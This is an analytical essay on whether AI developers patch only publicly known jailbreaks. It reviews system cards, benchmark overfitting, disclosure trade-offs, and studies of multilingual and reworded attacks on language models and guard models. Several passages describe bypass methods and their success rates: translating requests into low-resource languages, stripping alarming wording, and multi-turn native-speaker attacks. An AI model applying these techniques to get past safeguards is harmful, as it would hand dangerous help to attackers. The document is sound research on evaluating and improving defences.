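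An area missing from a system card may be one that the developer tested but chose not to report. Spanish isn't among the seven languages, though Anthropic has probably tested harmful requests in a language with around 500 million native speakers. Italian and Bengali are missing as well, so the list can't be used to compare a well-studied language with a widely spoken one. The card also has no separate section on harmful requests in speech or images, so it's unclear whether Anthropic tested them.

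Even the reported languages are hard to judge, because the published score combines all seven. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of requests, that score could mean that six languages scored 96% and the seventh only 87%. Readers of the card can't check for a gap like this, though a developer could easily do so with its own data.

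OpenAI's reports for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, also emphasise internal tests. Besides the cybersecurity jailbreaks and the difficult requests from real use, OpenAI reports safer handling of agents' tasks that involve fraud or planning violence, and more consistent limits for users under 18. OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. This is useful to know for jailbreak tests too, because a test that existed during training may have influenced that training.

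### Why public scores could attract effort

A public benchmark lets anyone run the same test on several companies' models. Customers and journalists can compare the scores, so a company benefits from advertising a good one. Managers then have a reason to make the score a target, and staff spend their time on whatever it measures. Work on a weakness that no benchmark covers may make the model safer, but the company gets no public credit for it.

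Suppose a safety team has one week to spare. It could reduce the attack success rate on an English benchmark from 4% to 3%, or on spoken Zulu from 60% to 40%. If the same number of people attack in each language, the Zulu work would prevent 20 times as many successful attacks, but only the English work would improve the company's published score.

There is some evidence that companies advertise this way. In the summary of its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the underlying model as its most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. But OpenAI advertised Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on a test that only OpenAI can run. A company can promote an improvement over its own previous model without any public benchmark, so developers have an incentive to improve on whatever they measure, and public tests only add a way to compare their models with competitors'.

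Public scores can also improve without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, hence the title. Jailbreak resistance seems less open to this, because the UK AI Security Institute could explain little of the variation in it by capability. Developers probably have to work on jailbreak resistance specifically to improve their scores.

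It is doubtful that developers do that work for the sake of a benchmark. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build AI safety benchmarks about how companies use them. The four who worked in industry described safety evaluations that relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One said safety benchmarks were often part of a company's "PR campaign". Another had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it.

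The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found mostly through their own professional contacts and social media. The participants had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and none gave jailbreaks as a focus. But their accounts fit Anthropic's system card, which reports mainly internal tests. If companies use public scores mainly for publicity and internal tests for decisions, benchmarks may have little influence on safety training. Published attacks could still influence it substantially, because a developer can train against an attack without caring about benchmark scores.

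Benchmarks might also enter training data by accident, though a model trained on a prompt doesn't necessarily learn to refuse it. One participant assumed that models would be trained on any prompt soon after he published it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. He was the only one of the five participants who regularly updated his benchmark.

### Replacing tests that have become too easy

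Developers can reply that they don't keep training towards the same public tests, because they drop tests that are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Three of the five people Li and colleagues interviewed described saturation as a common reason for retiring a benchmark.

In one of several documented cases, Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, because the benchmark was saturated. Anthropic now reports results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn each of 869 real vulnerabilities into a working attack. But ExploitGym is also public, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped develop it. Both benchmarks measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, so this case is weak evidence of how developers choose what to defend.

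Anthropic's tests for influence operations, such as running networks of fake social media accounts, are a better example. The company replaced its previous set with 16 broader scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. The new scenarios include less obvious forms of manipulation, and partial help with a harmful goal now counts as a failure. OpenAI similarly added a harder set of "challenge" tests to measure further progress on harmful requests and over-refusal.

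Developers don't always drop saturated tests. Fable 5.1's guard models saturate Anthropic's test of whether they recognise harmful cybersecurity requests, but the company still includes the result in its card. More importantly, a harder test usually covers the same subject as the one it replaces, as when Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity and influence operations tests. Harder tests push developers to keep working on areas they already measure, but don't lead them to a surface they have never tested.

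Measuring a weakness doesn't guarantee a fix, either. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, slightly below Opus 5's 96.34%, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported another small decline compared with Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. Anthropic may not have had time to respond between the two releases. It also grades these answers strictly, and many of the Fable 5.1 answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. With claude.ai's standing instructions, Fable 5.1's score rose to 99.53%. Still, Anthropic released the model knowing about the weakness, presumably because it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

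### Publishing a weakness in a neglected area

If public attention leads developers to fix flaws, a researcher who finds a weakness in a neglected language or medium faces an awkward choice. Publishing it may protect people later, but it tells attackers about it first. The outcome depends largely on how quickly the developer responds and how long the weakness would otherwise have lasted. Publication reduces total misuse if:

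monthly misuse after publication × months until the fix < monthly misuse without publication × months the flaw would otherwise last

Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw and misuse it twice a month, and the developer would take two years to find it on its own. Publishing the flaw raises misuse to 30 cases a month until the developer fixes it.

| Invented example | Fix takes 1 month | Fix takes 6 months |
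|---|---|---|
| Researcher publishes immediately | 30 cases | 180 cases |
| Researcher reports privately and publishes after the fix | 2 cases | 12 cases |
| Researcher tells nobody | 48 cases | 48 cases |

Immediate publication is better than silence here only if the developer needs less than 1.6 months (48 ÷ 30) to fix the flaw. Private reporting is much better than either if the developer acts on it. If the developer does nothing until a flaw becomes public, a private report leads to the same 48 cases as silence. This is a real possibility if public attention drives fixes, since a private report attracts none.

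Deciding whether to publish a flaw is harder when it affects a neglected attack surface, such as a low-resource language. The flaw may last for years because nobody else is looking for it, which is a reason to publish. But few attackers are likely to know about it, so publication could increase misuse considerably. The fix may also take longer than blocking one more technique in English, which large developers are used to doing. Protecting a low-resource language could require new training data and people who can check the model's answers in that language.

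The UK AI Security Institute compared a public attack that took ten minutes with a new one that took seven hours, which gives a rough idea of how much time publication can save an attacker. Much of the difference may come from the second model's stronger defences rather than from publication. The institute also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a new attack, in which case publication would help the least skilled attackers most.

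A common compromise in computer security is to report a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. This gives the developer time to prepare a fix and a reason to hurry. Publication also alerts other companies whose models may share the weakness, which a private report to one developer doesn't do. With open-weight models, however, publication may permanently expose the copies people have already downloaded.

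Researchers can also publish how often an attack works without releasing the prompts. Leaving out the prompts withholds most of the useful detail when an attack depends on elaborate wording. It withholds much less when a model complies with ordinary harmful requests in a particular language, because anyone who speaks that language then knows enough to try it.

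## Do models do better on published tests and attacks than on new ones?

If developers harden their models mainly against what outsiders publish, the models should resist published tests and attacks better than new ones of equal difficulty. Difficulty is hard to match, because the requests in public lists are often blunt and people who write new ones usually try to be subtler. A model could therefore do worse on the new requests even if its developer had never seen the public ones. It could also do worse because of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to other cases.

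A model could overfit to the harmful requests in public lists or to the methods attackers use to disguise them. The evidence on requests is more direct.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models that anyone can download. Each had to classify 1,445 English prompts as harmful or harmless. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the other 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. The accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B was 64.8% on the public prompts and 24.1% on the new ones.

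Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, and most of the guard models rarely make mistakes on harmless prompts. The last two columns of the table use Young's totals to remove this effect. They give ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
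|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (Nvidia) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's 26-point fall almost disappears. It missed nearly four in five harmful prompts whether they were public or new. Nemotron's fall shrinks from 41 points to between 22 and 31, while Qwen3Guard's is as large as before. The models that caught the most public attacks also fell the most on new ones. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because a model that catches few public attacks has little room to do worse.

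The new prompts were also harder. Many were disguised as ordinary professional questions, while the purpose of JailbreakBench's requests is obvious. Across all the guard models, between 8% and 24% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests got through, depending on the topic, compared with about 46% of the jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. Both sets were public, so publication can't explain the difference between them. It is probably due to disguise, which may also explain much of the further increase to 74% for new prompts disguised as research and 87% for those disguised as business.

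The 46% figure doesn't fit the attention explanation well. Those jailbreaks had circulated for about two years, and collections of them were free to download, yet nearly half still got past the guard models. Publishing an attack evidently doesn't ensure that guard model developers will train on it, or that the training will work if they do.

Some of the new prompts may also be mislabelled. Young's examples of hard-to-detect prompts include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). A guard model that allows this question is arguably correct. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they could have shared an overly broad idea of harm.

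Young accepts that the gap could come from a difference in style and that the results can't prove the models had trained on the public prompts. The study also left out the guard models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own services, because the terms of service restrict this kind of testing. The study is decent evidence that a high score on public prompts poorly predicts performance on subtler ones, but much weaker evidence that publication caused the gap.

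### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison needs two sets of requests that differ only in whether they are public. Researchers could write a single set, split it at random and publish one half, then test models from before and after publication on both halves.

Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of the requests in each half for models trained before publication. For later models, they succeed on 10% of the published half and 20% of the private half. Nobody outside the research team had seen the private requests, so at least 20 points of the improvement carried over to unseen requests. The extra 10-point fall on the published half is overfitting. Researchers would need about 200 requests in each half, more than all of Young's new prompts combined, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%.

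*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the original requests the same generation settings and number of chances as the attack. For example, if an attack gets five answers per request, researchers should ask the unchanged request five times. They should also keep the judging that guides an attack separate from the judging that produces the final result.

Near-duplicates would spoil a random split, because copies of the same request would end up in both halves. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the list, even at a strict similarity threshold. Removing near-duplicates at a slightly looser threshold left 207 requests. The same filter removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

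Even without duplicates, a random split can't detect overfitting to writing style. The same people wrote both halves in the same style, so a model that had learned to recognise that style would do well on both. Detecting this requires changing how the requests are written while keeping what they ask for.

### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter noticed that the requests in three public lists are full of words and phrases that openly show bad intent, which few real attackers would use. They had an AI model rewrite each request to remove this wording but keep the harmful purpose and the details. They then gave both versions to ten models per list, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4. The table shows average attack success rates.

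| List | Requests tested | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Models with a good safety record did little better than the rest. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 1.93% with the original requests to 82.61% with the rewritten ones against Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.42% to 79.71% against Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rewritten requests were held to a stricter standard, since an answer had to be practical as well as unsafe to count as a success. But GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so any error in how it decides what counts as the same harmful purpose would affect both steps. The rewriting also changed more than individual words, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of vocabulary alone.

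These results show that the models were much less safe than their results on the public lists suggested, but not that publication was the reason. To test that, Golchin and Wetter would have needed new requests with equally alarming wording. If the models had refused those as reliably as the public ones, the problem would be a general reliance on alarming words rather than training on particular lists.

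Golchin and Wetter also argue that developers' internal tests and safety training probably rely on the same cues, because the rewriting worked on every model even though they designed it entirely from public lists. But alarming words are a good sign of harmful intent in almost any collection of requests, including a company's own logs, so a developer that had never looked at AdvBench could still train a model to depend on them. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data company that may gain if developers decide they need better datasets.

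The models in the study are no longer current, and newer ones may depend less on wording. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives further figures from Franco's tests, including results for an attack that rewords each request once to be more persuasive, without seeing any of the model's replies. It succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. The earlier study used different requests, rewriting and judges, so these rates can't be compared directly with its figure of about 80%. Still, such low rates would be surprising if the models refused mainly because of alarming words. The rate rose to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, though a newer attacking model may account for some of the increase.

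Heavy use doesn't always make a public list easy, either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that runs the same tests on many models. When only perfect scores counted as passes, models passed 92% to 94% of the time on several sets of harmful requests, but only 67% of the time on HarmBench. HarmBench is one of the best-known lists, so its pass rate should be among the highest if fame drove safety training. The mix of requests may partly explain the low rate, since a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text and another quarter place the request in a longer passage. Golchin and Wetter used only the direct requests, and the models they tested complied with about one in ten. Pass rates may therefore vary more between kinds of request within a single famous list than between famous and obscure lists.

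### Do attacks stop working after publication?

If developers mainly patch published attacks, an attack should work much less well on models trained after it was published, but newer attacks should still work on those models. If developers make models more robust in general, old and new attacks should both succeed less often.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. It ordered the attacks by publication date and the models by release date. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. But the paper doesn't compare attacks published before a model's release with those published after it, so the decline could come from patching known attacks or from general improvement.

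Even a breakdown by age would have been hard to interpret. To keep the comparison fair and limit costs, Huang and colleagues prepared the attack prompts with the help of two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini. An attack tuned to an old model may fail on a new one because the two models differ, and retuning it for the new model might give a much higher success rate. Some small models also resisted because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave confused answers. A low success rate can therefore mean that the developer patched the model against the attack, that the attacker used an outdated version, or that the model wasn't capable enough for the attack to work.

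Attack success rates from old papers aren't a good baseline for new measurements, because the two may judge success differently. Huang and colleagues compared eight existing methods of judging jailbreaks with human labels on 330 model answers. The methods matched the labels between 29% and 81% of the time. One counted almost any cooperative answer as a success, while two others missed all the real successes. If a 2023 paper reports a 90% success rate and a new test finds 30%, much of the difference could come from the judging method.

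The industry consortium MLCommons had the same difficulty when it built a standard test from published attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the team could not reproduce some published success rates. The paper suggests that the older models may have been easier to attack, and that the original papers defined success differently, ranging from the lack of a clear refusal to an answer that fully meets the harmful goal.

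Other evidence on the age of attacks is ambiguous. *For Research Purpose Only* introduced an attack in 2026 and, after telling developers about it, retried it on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much less effective than before but still worked sometimes, while the older attacks in the comparison either failed or never got past the filters. If developers patch attacks as they learn of them, older attacks should do worse than new ones, as they did here. But researchers normally publish a new attack because it beats the old ones, so this one might have done best even without patching.

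*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) is harder to reconcile with systematic patching. It describes a system that automatically rebuilds attacks from their published papers, and reports the results of running them on ten models. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of the ten. Publication clearly doesn't lead every model developer to block an attack. It may do so at a few companies with the staff and motive, in which case an average over many companies' models would be misleading.

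### Detectors trained on old attacks

A separate jailbreak detector is easier to study than a complete commercial system because researchers can control which attacks it is trained on. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

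They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the latest prompts as the labels. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the unchanged one caught 95.8%, when each wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Retraining on the correct labels was no better, apparently because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to identify most new ones as variants of those it had been trained on.

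This only worked because the detector started with a month of labelled examples. When Piet and colleagues gave it only a week of examples, retraining it on its own labels made it slightly worse. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining, with one false alarm allowed per hundred harmless prompts. Errors in the early labels presumably fed into the later training.

The retrained detector did badly when Piet and colleagues tested it on two families of automatically generated attacks that weren't in its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from one family and 14% from the other. A second system, which looked at what a suspicious prompt could make a model do rather than at its wording, caught 51% and 79%, but it was less accurate than the retrained detector on the human-written jailbreaks.

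The two automated families were already public when the study began. They were new to the detector only because Piet and colleagues had left automated attacks out of its training, considering them expensive and less common in real use. A developer could reasonably make the same choice and leave the same gap.

Performance also depends on how much new attacks differ from old ones. The detector lost about five percentage points as attacks changed gradually over nine months, but it missed at least 86% of successful attacks from an unfamiliar family. A developer that keeps up with the jailbreaks people share may therefore be well protected against next month's variations but not against a new method.

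The gradual change is partly an artefact of how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by repeatedly sampling just 76 originals posted on one website and combining them with different harmful requests. They used the site's votes to estimate which originals people were using each day. If real users were more inventive than this estimate assumes, the unchanged detector's performance would have declined faster. The data are also from 2023, when jailbreaks were mostly single messages written by people. Attacks that take several messages, or that another AI model adapts as it goes, may change at a different pace.

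### Ten minutes and seven hours

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke one system's biology safeguards in ten minutes with a public attack, but needed over seven hours and a new attack for a system released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well once the testers had them.

One possible explanation is that the second developer had patched the public attack and done little else. Looking up an attack is quicker than inventing one, so patching the only known attack could increase the time needed to break the system from minutes to hours, even if the system was no more robust to new attacks. Alternatively, the second system may have been more robust in general. The institute credits both extra layers of defence, which could block new attacks, and faster patching of universal jailbreaks.

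The testers could separate these explanations by attacking the first system again without using anything public. If inventing an attack on it also took about seven hours, patching would account for the whole difference. If it took 30 minutes, most of the increase would reflect general robustness. The institute has published no such test, so its result shows that the defences improved but not how. The two systems may also have come from different companies, in which case the comparison doesn't show one developer's progress.

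The institute's wider findings suggest that patching varies a lot between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. All of the developers could have read about the same attacks, but they differed in how much they invested in defences and in which systems they protected with their best techniques.

### Tests that are harder to train against

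A held-out test prevents the most obvious kind of overfitting, but its prompts may still differ in difficulty from public ones, which was the main problem with Young's comparison. Testing a commercial model through the company's own service also gives the company every prompt, so the test stays held out only if the company agrees not to keep the prompts or train on them.

Another approach is a renewable benchmark, which researchers can rebuild with little effort when the old version becomes too familiar. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with HarmBench's 200 standard requests and uses published attack methods to turn them into a large pool of prompts, with four small open-weight models as practice targets. It then uses a program to select the 500 prompts that jailbreak the most practice models, and tests them on other models that played no part in the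 selection.

The table shows average success rates on the models that Zhang and colleagues held back.

| Set of prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| HarmBench requests with no disguise | 18.4% |
| HarmBench requests with jailbreaks that people had shared online | 27.4% |
| 500 prompts chosen at random from the new pool | 53.1% |
| 500 prompts chosen for success on the practice models | 81.8% |

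The new prompts exposed far more weaknesses than the old ones, although both made the same requests. The attack methods were also public, so this is further evidence that developers hadn't blocked everything in the literature. The old shared jailbreaks were much less effective than the newer academic methods, as we would expect if developers had patched them. But the old jailbreaks are fixed texts, while the academic methods adapt each prompt to its request, so age may not explain the difference.

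The program chose the prompts because they had succeeded, so the 81.8% figure doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed. It is mainly useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Success rates differed widely between models. For example, the rate was 7.0% for one variant of Llama 3 and 97.4% for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

A renewable benchmark is useful only if each new version gives similar results. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a second version with none of the original prompts and ranking ten models with both. The two versions put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.822, where 1 means perfect agreement). Practising on a family of models also didn't noticeably bias the results against that family. When they removed Llama models from the practice set, success rates on the two other Llama models they checked changed by 0.2 and 1.4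 points. MLCommons is stricter and, as a rule, doesn't test models used to create or tune its attacks.

Renewing the benchmark makes it pointless to memorise particular prompts, but the benchmark still depends on choices made by public researchers. Its requests come from HarmBench, its methods come from published papers, and it uses only English text. A developer could run the same process and train on the results, which would probably improve its model's score on later versions. The model might still comply with a harmful request in spoken Bengali or on a topic that HarmBench leaves out. To find weaknesses like these, testers need new requests and new attack surfaces as well as new wording.

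A more basic objection to held-out tests is that outsiders can't check them. Young withheld the detailed templates behind the new prompts to prevent misuse, so readers can't tell how many of the supposedly harmful ones resemble the innocuous question about social engineering. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the systems in its comparison or give details of its high-risk tasks. Both have good reasons, since a list of prompts that defeat current defences would help attackers. But readers have to trust that the prompts were harmful, the judging was fair and the difficulty was comparable, just as they would if a company announced an excellent score on its own secret test.

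Testers can partly solve this problem. Before testing, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the prompts, which reveals nothing about them but lets the testers prove later that nobody changed the test after seeing the results. They can let an independent reviewer read everything, or release a random sample. They can also publish each set in full when a new one replaces it. Outsiders could then check the old results, though by then the company may have replaced the model, and attackers could use any prompts that still worked.

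## Has safety improved only in the languages that researchers tested?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages. The rate for high-resource languages was below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), a review of 50 studies. MultiJail, a translated benchmark that appeared at about the same time, let anyone measure the gap. In early tests, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones.

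MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. If developers strengthen models only where public researchers have attacked them, models should by now refuse reliably in these three languages but remain weak in comparable languages that MultiJail leaves out, such as Hausa and Yoruba. If safety training generalises across languages, or developers find weaknesses on their own, refusals should have improved in both groups.

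### MultiJail on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran MultiJail in all ten of its languages on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses, or two per prompt in each language from each model. Responses were unsafe 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table shows the difference for each model. A positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

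| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (Meta) | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (LG) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.3 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | −1.1 |
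| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | −1.5 |

Three models account for the entire remaining gap, since the other ten average −0.2 points. Two of the three are small, but size can't fully explain the gap, because the third, Mistral Large 3, is very large, and Gemma-2-9B is small but has almost no gap.

Lee and colleagues write that the gap is within one point of zero for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this. They also report that the overall 2.3-point difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), which is surprising given the size of the sample. If each response counted separately, chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the test presumably used far fewer data points. It is also odd that they mark Qwen 3's 1.5-point gap as significant but not Llama 3.1-8B's 17.4-point gap.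 I would therefore give more weight to the sizes of the gaps than to the significance tests, and the gaps are small for most of the large developers' models.

The small gap suggests that most of these models now treat the two groups of languages alike. That doesn't make the models safe, because more than a fifth of the responses were unsafe even in high-resource languages. Italian is in one group and Bengali in the other, so if each language resembles its group, neither researchers' attention nor the number of speakers makes much difference to how well these models protect a language's speakers.

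Anthropic reported testing Fable 5.1, a later model, in seven languages, which did not include MultiJail's three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Claude may have become as safe in these three languages as in English without much direct work on them, or Anthropic may have trained on them without reporting it.

### Languages outside MultiJail

Only one of the studies here, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), tests leading models in a low-resource language that MultiJail omits. It compares English with Hausa, a major West African language. The tests used 60 harmful requests about crimes in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and home-made guns, each in four framings. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the results.

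| Model | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | −14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% | +7.5 |

The results for OpenAI's models fit the attention explanation. GPT-5.2 had no safety gap in MultiJail's languages, while its close predecessor GPT-5.1 was much less safe in Hausa than in English. The drop was largest for plain, direct requests, where the share of safe answers fell from 61.7% to 30.0%. The other two models don't fit the explanation, since neither did worse in Hausa. Claude appeared safer in Hausa than in English, but with 240 prompts in each language, the difference could be chance. Said and Sani attribute it to Claude refusing when it is uncertain, but they tested no harmless requests, so they can't tell caution from good judgement.

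Another of their figures is wrong or needs explaining. They count 18 requests that GPT-5.1 handled safely in English but not in Hausa, yet its safe answers fell from 109 in English to 74 in Hausa, so there should be at least 35 such requests. A single study with this problem is weak evidence for a claim about OpenAI's priorities.

The remaining comparisons use smaller or older models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages on three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested 75 HarmBench requests in English and five other languages on Llama-3.1-8B. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested 47 MultiJail prompts, translated into four African languages, on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku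 and DeepSeek-V3. All three used machine translation. The table compares languages inside and outside MultiJail on the same model.

| Study and model | Attack success, languages in MultiJail | Attack success, languages outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili 96% | Scottish Gaelic 90%, Yoruba 75% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili and Bengali 10.7% each | Hindi, Yoruba and Tagalog 8.4% combined |
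| Marx and Dunaiski, DeepSeek-V3 | Swahili 13.0% | isiZulu 17.4% |

MultiJail's languages aren't clearly better protected in any row. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 is about two prompts. All of these models came out after MultiJail, so their developers could have trained on its languages, but Swahili, one of them, is still among the least protected.

The rows aren't comparable with one another. Ifebi and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for Yoruba on Llama-3.1-8B. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the same model gave unsafe answers to at most 8 of 75 Yoruba requests. The two studies used different requests and defined success differently. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, even if it was useless to an attacker. The other team counted only answers that a small version of Llama Guard labelled unsafe. A larger version missed most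 of the harmful prompts in Young's tests. The true rate is probably between the two results.

Simple translation mostly failed against the seven models that Marx and Dunaiski tested. It didn't succeed more than 10% of the time in any language, except against DeepSeek-V3. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of MultiJail's Swahili prompts. The low rates in the new test include Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu, which aren't in MultiJail, so safety has improved beyond the benchmark's languages. This is moderately good evidence that safety training generalises, but researchers may still have studied languages outside MultiJail. For example, isiZulu and Scottish Gaelic both appear in safety papers that Yong and colleagues surveyed.

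Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that a safety gap persists between languages. But some of the most striking results they cite are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those results are weak evidence that the gap remains in later models.

### A joint test by government institutes

Governments have also tested safeguards in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's AI safety institute and its counterparts elsewhere tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language then checked the models' answers.

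Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time. MultiJail includes Korean and Swahili but not Japanese, so once again, being in the benchmark made no obvious difference. Japanese also has plenty of text and many paying customers, which counts against a simple explanation based on resources or market size.

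English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the best other language outperformed English by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. Vij and colleagues call their results indicative because they mostly ran each test once and had few annotators per language.

The exercise also showed that an AI judge can be unreliable outside English. The judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

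*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates this exercise to February 2025. The institutes' network published results from one more exercise, a July 2025 test of agents, and the paper reports finding none after that. The only joint government test focused on chatbot safeguards across languages therefore covers models that are no longer current.

### Poor translation can look like a strong defence

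An attack may fail in isiXhosa because the model refuses, or because the translation is too poor for the model to understand the request. Marx and Dunaiski investigated this using conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful goal over several messages. They first sent fixed scripts to seven models, using machine translation for every language except English. Native speakers then improved the opening message and continued the conversation themselves with GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok. The table shows average success rates.

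| Language | Fixed script | Native speakers | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

In isiZulu and isiXhosa, attack success was about a quarter higher than with the fixed scripts. The paper's conclusion gives increases of 30.6% and 28.6%, which don't match its table. Marx and Dunaiski take the rise as confirmation that poor translation, rather than stronger safeguards, had kept success low in these languages.

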